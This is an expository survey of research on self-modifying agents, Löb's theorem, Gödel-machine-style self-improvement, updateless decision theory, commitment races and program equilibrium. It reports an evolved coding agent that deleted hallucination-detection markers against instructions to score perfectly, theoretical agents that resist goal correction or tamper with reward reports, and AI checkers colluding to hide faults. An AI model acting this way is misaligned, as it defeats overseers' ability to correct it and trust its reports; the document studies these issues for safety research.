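Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent whose actions each have two parts:

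$$a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1}).$$

Here $\check a_t$ is what the agent does to the world, such as a chess move, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that does not modify itself selects its current policy again at every step. In another version of the model, the agent selects its next *utility function* $u_{t+1}$, which scores histories between 0 and 1, and its future self acts to maximise this utility.

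The agent selects a name for a policy, such as the text of a program, rather than the policy itself. A policy must specify an action for every history, and histories now include the agent's earlier selections, so there are always more policies than names, and some policies have no name.

Everitt and colleagues count an action as self-modification only if it replaces the agent's strategy. Ordinary learning doesn't qualify, because they treat a learner as following a single strategy throughout.

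### Three ways to value the future

Suppose the agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. Typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

Let $h'$ be the history after the action and the agent's next observation. Let $u$ and $\pi$ be the present utility function and policy, and $u'$ and $\pi'$ the ones that will be in force after the action. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas:

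$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u'(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big],\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big],\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\big].
\end{aligned}$$

In each line, $V$ is the value of everything later, calculated the same way, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A *hedonistic* agent scores each moment with the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent scores the whole future with its present utility function but predicts its later actions as if its policy could not change. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that it will follow whatever policy it selects.

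Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per move on average by its original utility function, but would earn only 0.1 if it stopped caring about winning. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a steady 0.5 per move is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. The three agents value their options as follows:

| Agent | Keeping the original goal | Switching to the easy goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Might do either |
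| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

The realistic agent's 1.4 is 0.5 for the present move plus $0.9 \times 1$ for all the careless moves afterwards. Switching is actually worth 1.4 by the original goal, whichever agent does it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than always selecting the easy goal. Once the hedonistic agent has switched to that goal, it has no reason to play good chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving and stopping anyone from restoring the old goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to switching, so it might switch by accident or damage its own circuits.

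### When self-modification is harmless

The main theorem concerns an agent whose first policy, $\pi_1$, is optimal by the realistic formula. Whatever the agent goes on to observe, each later policy $\pi_t$ then chooses an action just as good as the one $\pi_1$ would have chosen:

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h_t, \pi_t(h_t)\big) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h_t, \pi_1(h_t)\big).$$

The subscript 1 means that the agent uses its original utility function for scoring. The agent can still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but only in ways that serve its original goal equally well.

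Suppose the agent is acting optimally and considers a next policy that would act badly after some observation. The model assumes that the agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so selecting this policy would lower its expected utility. The agent therefore won't select it, and its next policy will also act optimally. The same argument applies to the policy after that.

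The theorem requires an agent that chooses perfectly from the start and knows what every modification would do. It also assumes that the agent's utility and observations don't depend on the modifications themselves, so nobody rewards or punishes it for its code. The theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a new policy may contain terrible instructions for situations the agent never expects to enter. These instructions would matter if the agent entered such a situation by mistake.

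Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. A realistic agent will resist the engineers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. If they wanted the agent to keep learning what its goal should be, it will prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also allows the agent to tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins, because this changes the agent's observations but not its utility function.

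Everitt and colleagues also prove that every self-modifying policy can be redescribed as one that never modifies itself but takes the same actions in the world and has the same realistic value. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a similar construction, in which the agent only pretends to modify itself. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot goes through the motions and then acts as the rewired robot would have. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the robot gains nothing by really rewiring itself. But it might gain something if the new circuits were faster, or if other agents could inspect them and respond to the commitment they contained.

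### Trusting a successor one can't predict

The assumption that a realistic agent knows exactly how each possible successor would behave is least plausible for the modifications that matter most. An agent that rewrites itself to play better chess can't predict all the new version's moves, because if it could, it would already play that well. It has to judge the successor from general facts about how it makes decisions. For such cases, Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They apply this definition to a single agent at two different times and also to people and AI systems.

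The present agent might try to base this trust on proof. Suppose the successor takes an action only after proving in a formal system $T$ that the action is safe, and the present agent also reasons in $T$. Let $P$ be the statement that a certain action is safe, and write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". The present agent knows that the successor will take the action only if $\Box P$. To conclude that the action is safe, it needs $\Box P \rightarrow P$. It needs this for every action, because it doesn't know which ones the successor will take.

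A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. It applies to any formal system that can express a reasonable amount of arithmetic. Demski and Garrabrant write it as

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P.$$

In other words, if $T$ proves that its proofs of $P$ are reliable, then $T$ already proves $P$. The argument goes as follows:

1. Construct a sentence $L$ that is equivalent in $T$ to $\Box L \rightarrow P$. Roughly, $L$ means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $P$ is true".
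2. If $T$ proves $L$, it can also verify that proof, so it proves $\Box L$. Together, $L$ and $\Box L$ give $P$. $T$ can follow this reasoning about itself, so it proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box P$.
3. Suppose $T$ also proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. Combining this with step 2, it proves $\Box L \rightarrow P$.
4. This is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ has proved $L$, and by verifying that proof it also proves $\Box L$.
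5. From $\Box L$ and step 3, $T$ proves $P$.

Let $P$ be "deleting all the backups is safe". An agent that can prove in advance that its successor would be right about $P$ has already proved that deleting the backups is safe. If it could prove the same for every statement, it could prove anything, including falsehoods. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for much the same reason once their sentences can refer to themselves, and most models of agency rely on one of these logics.

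The agent could reason in a stronger system that includes the assumption that $T$ is sound. It could then trust a successor that uses $T$, but each successor would need a weaker system than the agent that approved it. An agent that started ten levels above $T$ could approve only ten such rewrites before its successors reached $T$.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes both as endless sequences of agents, each able to justify activating the next, whose deductive power never falls below a set level. Both are hard to recommend as designs. In one, the agents' mathematics can imply that standard set theory contains a contradiction. The paper itself suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting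 which parts of its code it may rewrite.

### Trust without proof

Another way around the problem is to use probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this with an agent that decides how to respond to each observation separately by maximising expected utility. The agent doesn't know what it will choose in other situations, but it knows it will use the same rule.

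They consider modifications that force one particular response to one later observation. Their argument has three steps:

1. Forcing the response is worth the same as pretending to modify oneself and then giving that response anyway.
2. This is worth no more than pretending and then giving the best response.
3. The agent expects its later self to give the best response without being forced.

So the agent gains nothing by forcing its later self to do anything. It concludes this without knowing what its later self will do.

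The weak point is step 3, which requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it had already found the best response. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They admit this comes close to assuming the agent can predict its successor. They also assume the agent's separate choices are already coordinated, since otherwise it might want to modify itself to coordinate them. They call their results mathematical sketches, and so far these replace the problem of proving that the agent's own reasoning is sound with a strong assumption that its estimates are good.

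### Accepting a rewrite by proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, which he proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that it should. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the design formally. The machine's state includes its inputs, its outputs and the software it is running, and a hardwired rule computes each state from the previous one and the environment. Part of the software searches for proofs. The machine can overwrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that

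$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

Here $u$ is the expected utility of each option. The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so an accepted rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the machine's axioms and utility function. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a rewrite is useful from proving that it lets the machine solve tasks that were beyond its resources.

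A rewrite that replaces the proof searcher seems likely to run into Löb's theorem, because the machine would have to justify relying on the new searcher's proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a more practical difficulty with the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help, or it might confuse the language model that has to use it, and nobody knows how to prove which.

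### Accepting a rewrite by test

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests its rewrites. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model with frozen weights and some Python code. The code gives the model its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have produced few working descendants.
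2. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. This turned out to be useful because two of the steps that led to the best agent lowered the score. Neither step would have been easy to justify at the time by the Gödel machine's standard.

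Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the changes. They also tested the best agents on the other benchmark and with other language models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark used for evolution | Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
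| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The SWE-bench figures are useful only for comparing agents within this experiment. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset whose tasks people had checked were solvable. But in February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the subset's problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The doubled score on Polyglot of an agent that had evolved on SWE-bench is better evidence of a real improvement, because that agent could not have adapted to Polyglot's tasks. The gain on SWE-bench of an agent that had evolved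 on Polyglot is much smaller. If that test used 200 tasks, as some of the others did, the agent solved nine more tasks, which could be chance.

Two comparisons suggest that both the self-modification and the archive helped. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working version, a bad change made later improvements harder. The changes were fairly modest. For example, the best agents could edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and could make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose among them.

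### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault in the language model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes made up tool calls and their results, including reports that all the tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was probably imitating a tool call. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided the fault.

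One agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. With no markers to copy, the model could go on inventing tool calls undetected. Another agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the real problem. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found this sort of cheating more common when the agents could see them.

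Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. If the machine's utility function were the detector's score, removing the markers could be provably beneficial. A proof can make it more certain that a rewrite serves the stated goal, but not that the stated goal is what the designers had in mind.

### What the successors can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changes its language model, its archive rules or its method of picking parents. One can therefore describe the whole system as a fixed program that stores its agents as data and follows the same strategy throughout, even though the agents' strategies change.

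Later systems change more of these parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses parents by estimating how productive each agent's whole line of descendants will be, because the best coder may not be the best at improving itself. According to the survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this quantity would be enough to simulate the Gödel machine, but their system has only an estimate. It solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a figure with the same limitations as the earlier ones.

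*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools, and therefore part of its code, while working on a task. Dream-RSI, another system covered by *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, improves the policy for exploring possible solutions and leaves the coding agent unchanged, which is roughly the reverse of what the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

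*Hyperagents* (2026) puts the agent that does the tasks and the procedure for improving it into a single program, all of which the system can edit. The agent can then change how it proposes and applies its next improvements, including for tasks other than coding. One can still describe such a system as a fixed program with changing data, but the data include the rules for changing the data. Someone who knew only the fixed program could therefore predict very little of what the system would do after a few hundred rewrites.

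## Choosing a whole policy when others can predict it

If an agent never forgets anything and nobody can foresee its policy, it can do equally well by choosing a complete policy in advance or by finding the best action at each step. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) cites a well-known theorem that, with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal at the outset if and only if the decision maker never comes to prefer a different one while carrying it out. The theorem can fail for people who forget, and a similar conflict between planning in advance and choosing at each step arises when others can predict an agent's policy. The best policy may then include actions that look like mistakes when the agent has to take them.

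### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so he must follow the same rule at both.

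If he can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every exit and get 1, since a plan to exit gets him 0. If he can, he might continue with probability $p$, drawn afresh at each exit. He then reaches the motel with probability $p^2$ and home with probability $p(1-p)$, so the plan is worth

$$p^2 + 4p(1-p) = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals $4/3$. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always continue" would give an expected payoff of at most 1, so the equivalence in Kuhn's theorem between the two ways of randomising fails for this driver.

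Now he comes to an exit. He knew that he would, so he has learned nothing new. Under his plan he always visits the first exit and visits the second two thirds of the time, so he believes that he is at the first with probability $1/(1+\tfrac23) = 3/5$. If he picks a new $p$ for this exit and any later one, he expects

$$\tfrac35\,(4p-3p^2) + \tfrac25\,(4-3p).$$

His original plan now scores 1.6, but $p = 1/3$ scores 1.8, so he prefers to change. Yet if he makes this change at every exit, he will average only 1.

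His calculation mixes two plans: he computes the belief of 3/5 as if he followed the old plan at any earlier exit, but computes the payoffs as if he will follow the new one from here on. If he updates the belief to match $p = 1/3$, it rises to 3/4, and the best $p$ becomes 1/2. Repeating these two steps leads to $p = 4/9$, where the belief and the plan agree. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent strategy, but its expected payoff is about 1.19, which is less than $4/3$.

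### Controlling one choice or both

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can determine what he does there but not what he does at the other. He should therefore hold the other choice fixed at the planned 2/3 and compare his two present options:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{exit:}\quad & \tfrac35 \times 0 + \tfrac25 \times 4 = 1.6,\\
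\text{continue:}\quad & \tfrac35\left(\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 4\right) + \tfrac25 \times 1 = 1.6.
\end{aligned}$$

The options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan of 2/3. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes that he only seems to be in danger of abandoning it.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein question why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances at the next exit. The method also gives no answer if he can't randomise. If he plans to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting is worth 2 on average and continuing is worth 1. If he plans to exit, he must be at the first exit, and continuing would take him home. He would therefore want to abandon either plan, although continuing is clearly the better one.

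In the post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver doesn't just remember or recompute his original plan and carry it out. Wei Dai favours *updateless decision theory* (UDT), under which an agent works out which policy is best given what it knew before making any observations, and then follows that policy. The policy can still prescribe different actions after different observations. In Wei Dai's version of the driver's problem, a small program represents the highway and calls the same decision function at both exits, with a random input each time. The function calculates that the average payoff is highest if it returns "exit" for a third of the inputs.

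This calculation never uses the probability of being at the first exit. Wei Dai concedes that this makes the theory less satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. That probability does affect how the driver values the trip at an exit. The value is $4/3$ in the bar but 1.6 at every exit, because drives that reach both exits count twice in the second figure. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) note in *The Forgetful Passenger* that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when nobody learns anything new.

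Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a version in which the driver can rewrite himself. A program computes his rational probability of continuing, and at each exit he can keep the program or replace it with one that continues with some other fixed probability. If the program gives 2/3, the replacement uses 1/3, and he has kept the program at any earlier exit, then his expected utility at an exit is 1.6 if he keeps it and 1.8 if he replaces it. Maximizing expected utility therefore means accepting the replacement, but a driver who accepts every such offer gets 1 on average. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether he is choosing one action at an exit or the policy for both exits.

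### When somebody else does the predicting

*Absent minded driver dilemma* points out that nobody in this story predicts what the driver will do. His choices are linked only because he follows the same rule twice. When others can predict an agent's policy, they may act on the prediction, so what the policy prescribes for a situation can have effects even if that situation never arises.

Suppose a blackmailer can damage a firm's computers. Once a threat arrives, paying costs the firm 1 and refusing costs it 10, so paying is the better action. But the blackmailer studies each firm before making a threat, and threatens only those it expects to pay. If its predictions are always right, a firm that always refuses loses nothing, while one that always pays loses 1. If the blackmailer misjudges firms with probability $e$, a refusing firm loses $10e$ on average and a paying firm loses $1-e$. Refusing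 is the better policy as long as $e$ is below $1/11$, or about 9%.

An updateless firm refuses to pay even after a threat arrives, although refusing then costs it 9 more than paying. A firm that intends to refuse but gives in when threatened gets no benefit from its intention, because its complete strategy is to pay, and a blackmailer who can predict that strategy will threaten the firm.

### Four levels of choice in Chicken

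The blackmailer chooses in view of how the firm would react, and the firm can choose its way of reacting with that in mind. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, an online post, arranges such choices in levels and distinguishes them by type. A type $X \to Y$ is the type of a function that takes an $X$ and returns a $Y$. If $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the actions of players A and B, A's first four levels are as follows:

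| Level | Type | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $A_0$ | Chooses an action |
| 1 | $B_0 \to A_0$ | Reacts to B's action |
| 2 | $(A_0 \to B_0) \to A_0$ | Chooses an action in view of how B reacts |
| 3 | $((B_0 \to A_0) \to B_0) \to (B_0 \to A_0)$ | Chooses a way of reacting in view of how B chooses actions |

B's levels are the same with the letters swapped. Above level 1, the general rule is $A_{n+2} = B_{n+1} \to A_n$.

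In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets $-1$ and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and each gets $-10$.

At level 0, A must choose without observing B. If B goes straight with probability $q$, A's average payoff is $1 - 11q$ from going straight and $-q$ from swerving. A should therefore go straight only if $q$ is below $1/10$.

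At level 1, A sees B's action first. A's best reply is to swerve if B goes straight and to go straight if B swerves. This works well against an opponent who acts blindly, but two players who both react this way may never settle. If both begin by swerving, both then go straight, then both swerve again, and so on. If the players may randomise, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a stable pair of plans exists, but not that they will find it by reacting to each other. The post also objects that the best-reply rule behind Nash equilibrium assumes a player can change its action without the other responding, which is strange if the players can read each other's minds.

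At level 2, A knows B's whole rule for reacting and can work out what each action would lead to:

| How B reacts | A's payoff from going straight | A's payoff from swerving | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the best reply | 1 | $-1$ | Straight |
| Copies A | $-10$ | 0 | Swerve |
| Always goes straight | $-10$ | $-1$ | Swerve |
| Always swerves | 1 | 0 | Straight |

If B plays the best response to A's move, A can tear out the steering wheel and throw it out the window. B sees that A will go straight, so B swerves.

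At level 3, A chooses one of these ways of reacting, knowing that B will inspect it before choosing an action. If B would give way to a driver who can't turn, A should commit to going straight whatever B does, for instance by putting a rock on the accelerator. But if B would go straight no matter how A reacts, A should keep the best-reply rule and swerve.

A player at level 0, 2 or 3 may therefore go straight, so someone who sees only this action can't tell the player's level. An experimenter would have to change the opponent to find out. For example, a player at level 2 swerves if the opponent's rule is to copy, but a player at level 0 has no access to that rule.

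At level 3, the best reaction sometimes depends on what the other player does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, A can commit to copying B's action. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. A can do even better by committing to defect if B defects and to cooperate only slightly more than a third of the time if B cooperates. B still averages slightly more than 1 by cooperating, while A averages about 4.3. Learners find this kind of extortion when they shape an opponent.

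The post adds an option to the prisoner's dilemma that sets off a nuclear weapon, by far the worst outcome for both players. A player at level 3 can then threaten to use the weapon if the other player defects, and defect if the other cooperates. The natural defence is at level 4, where a player chooses a way of responding to threats that gives nobody a reason to make them. People reach this level without formal theory when they refuse to give in to blackmail because giving in would invite more.

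### Where updateless choice fits

A similar ladder describes an agent in an environment. An environment is the counterpart of a policy: it takes a history that ends in an action and returns an observation. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies and $E$ the set of environments, the next two rungs are:

| Agent's side | Environment's side |
|---|---|
| Planning process, $E \to \Pi$ | Policy-dependent environment, $\Pi \to E$ |
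| Policy selection, $(\Pi \to E) \to \Pi$ | Environment that responds to the planning process, $(E \to \Pi) \to E$ |

A planning process takes an environment and returns a good policy for it. A policy-dependent environment responds to the policy itself, as the blackmailer does. This ladder differs slightly from the one for games because a policy-dependent environment returns a whole environment rather than a single observation.

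A planner in the blackmail example can get stuck paying. Given an environment with threats, it returns the policy of paying, and given that policy, the blackmailer keeps making threats. In other cases, the policy and the environment may keep changing in response to each other indefinitely. According to the post, real planners avoid this loop because they don't know which environment they are in, so they choose a policy that does well across a mixture of simple environments.

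Updateless decision theory belongs on the rung for policy selection. It takes as input how the environment responds to each possible policy, compares paying under threat with refusing and receiving no threat, and picks the better policy. There is no loop, because the environment responds to the policy but not to how the agent selected it. Environments on the last rung do respond to how an agent plans, for example by exploiting shortcuts in a limited agent's search. According to the post, this idea has not really come up in practice.

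The post's author also concludes that an agent is just its strategy, and that a utility function shouldn't be part of the basic definition. The sun rises whatever anyone does, like a player at level 0, and a virus responds to the choice of drug, like a player at level 1. Giving either one a utility function wouldn't change what it does. One commenter replies that a rational agent's strategy comes from applying its utility function to the game and its opponents, but agrees that the strategy doesn't determine the utility function, so an observer who knew an agent's whole strategy might still not know what it wanted.

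### Equals who commit and crash

If one player is exactly one level above the other, play always ends in a pair of actions. For example, if player A is at level 3 and player B is at level 2, A inspects how B chooses and picks a rule for reacting to B's action. B inspects that rule and picks an action, and the rule then determines A's action. This assumes that A can predict B while B can observe only the result of A's reasoning, so the hierarchy doesn't naturally model two players of equal standing.

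One might give each player two rules: a level-1 rule that gives the best reply to the other's action, and a level-2 rule that picks the best action given the other's reactions. If we start with A's level-2 rule, A goes straight and B swerves. Starting with B's reverses the roles. If each player starts with its own level-2 rule, both go straight and crash.

AI safety researchers call this the *commitment races* problem. Each player wants to commit before the other does, after thinking as little as possible about what the other might do. Finding out the opponent's level and going one higher doesn't help, because two players who both do this will keep moving up forever. Moving up a level changes which choices the players make but not the conflict between them, because the race is itself a game of Chicken. If one player commits alone, that player wins 1 and the other loses 1. If both commit,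 they get $-10$ each, and if both hold back and swerve, they get 0.

More players make the problem worse. If one of three players is a level above the others, it can settle its own choice first, but the other two still face each other on the same level. One commenter suggests that much of the regress would disappear if players were penalized for computation, since they might then accept a lower but safer payoff. That might limit how many levels the players go up, but it wouldn't determine which of two players on the same level should swerve.

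### The metathreat hierarchy

Vanessa Kosoy's *metathreat hierarchy*, which the post also describes, starts with both players on the same level. A strategy takes the other player's strategy from one level down and returns a random choice among one's own strategies at that lower level:

$$A_{n+1} = B_n \to \Delta(A_n), \qquad B_{n+1} = A_n \to \Delta(B_n).$$

As the players respond to each other, they generate a random sequence of pairs of lower-level strategies. Under certain conditions, each pair comes up a fixed proportion of the time in the long run, wherever the sequence starts. One then draws a pair, using these proportions as probabilities, and repeats the procedure one level down until only actions are left.

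In Chicken, the last step could have one player at a time, picked at random, revise its action, choosing the best reply with probability 0.99 and the opposite with probability 0.01. In the long run, A alone goes straight 49.5% of the time, B alone does so 49.5% of the time, and they crash 0.5% of the time. Each player's average payoff is $-0.05$, compared with $-0.1$ in the equilibrium where each independently goes straight with probability $1/10$. The procedure therefore lets two identical players settle who swerves without ranking one above the other.

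However, the players must draw the pair of actions together, as if obeying the same traffic light, so the method, according to the post, assumes randomness that both can observe. Timing also matters, because if both players in the example revised simultaneously, all four outcomes would be equally common and they would crash a quarter of the time.

The hierarchy extends to three or more players more easily than the ladder does, but according to the post, fairly little else is known about it. A commenter raises the difficulty that a player might see an action that doesn't fit the policy it has seen. The author presents this as an unfinished draft, reports little progress with the framework, and says it may be a bad way to think about these problems.

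### Strategies that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a more concrete way for equals to predict each other in 2004. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and the programs then choose the actions. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write this as an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a larger game whose actions are programs:

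$$U_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ \geq\ U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every program } \pi_i'.$$

Here $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, and $-i$ stands for the other player.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits a different program instead, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium. But CliqueBot defects even if the other program differs only by an extra space.

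DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is less strict about which programs it cooperates with. It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate.

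Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for a self-modifying agent to trust its successor, helps explain this result. Let $P$ be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, and ignore the length limit for now. If the system proves $P$, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, so $P$ is true. The system can verify this from the code, so it proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. By Löb's theorem, it then proves $P$, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

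Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a *folk theorem*, a general result that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure alone. The players still have to agree on one of these outcomes.

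In Chicken, for example, a program could swerve if the other program is identical and otherwise go straight. Two copies of this program are in equilibrium, because each gets 0 and a player who switched to another program would get at most $-1$. Players can therefore avoid a crash by submitting the same code. But if two groups write such programs separately and the code differs in any detail, both programs go straight and crash.

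Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information about each other: a probability distribution over the programs the other player might have submitted. If this distribution is the same for every program, the game reduces to the ordinary one. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that replicator dynamics selected. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems meant to check each other, where cooperation is unwelcome if it means covering up each other's faults.

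### Language models that write the programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can play such games. They first asked models to read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models did worse on strategies that randomise.

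Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a model with this ability could recognise a conditional cooperator and reciprocate. The test doesn't quite show that, because a model can correctly predict that tit-for-tat will cooperate here without inferring that tit-for-tat punishes defection.

In the main experiment, two copies of the language model Kimi K2 played against each other by writing Python programs. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, the programs received each other's code and played ten rounds, after which each model could study the other's last program and write a new one. The researchers told each model to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to use deception where it helped. They ran ten matches for each pairing in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a grid game in which players collect coins. In the grid game, a player who takes a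 coin of the other's colour gains one point and the other player loses two.

All three types did best against the cooperative type. The other two types exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive type didn't do substantially better than its opponents. In GPT-4o's classification of the programs, cooperative models mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, and only deceptive models used feints much.

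After the first stage, the programs relied much less on reading the opponent's code. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat. But the models kept reacting to each other between stages. In the later stages, GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of their responses as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The adaptation moved from the programs to the models that rewrote them. As with Adaptive Pavlov, whether the players changed strategy depends on whether "strategy" means the submitted program or the model's rule for writing programs.

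This shift weakens the experiment as evidence for program equilibrium, because tit-for-tat can produce cooperation without access to code. Two plain tit-for-tat programs aren't an exact equilibrium in a ten-round game. A program that defects only in the last round gets 32 against tit-for-tat instead of 30. To deter this, a program would have to detect the planned defection in the other program's code.

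Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner claim only approximate equilibria. They applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs of the three types. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over the whole population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative models was stable, and so was one of only deceptive models. The analysis compared only these three types, so it doesn't show whether some other program could have beaten them.

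## Inferring an AI system's strategy from its behaviour and internals

Researchers usually have to infer a language model's strategy from a record of its moves, whereas players in an open-source game can read each other's programs. Researchers may also have the reasons the model gave for its moves and, occasionally, access to the activity inside the network. Many strategies fit any one record, so an inference from moves alone also depends on which strategies the researcher considers.

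### Fitting strategies to a record of play

Economists first faced the problem of inferring strategies from behaviour when studying people. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer decided at random after each round whether to continue. Each student played between 23 and 77 games. The paper also introduced *strategy frequency estimation*, a method for estimating how common different strategies are in a group.

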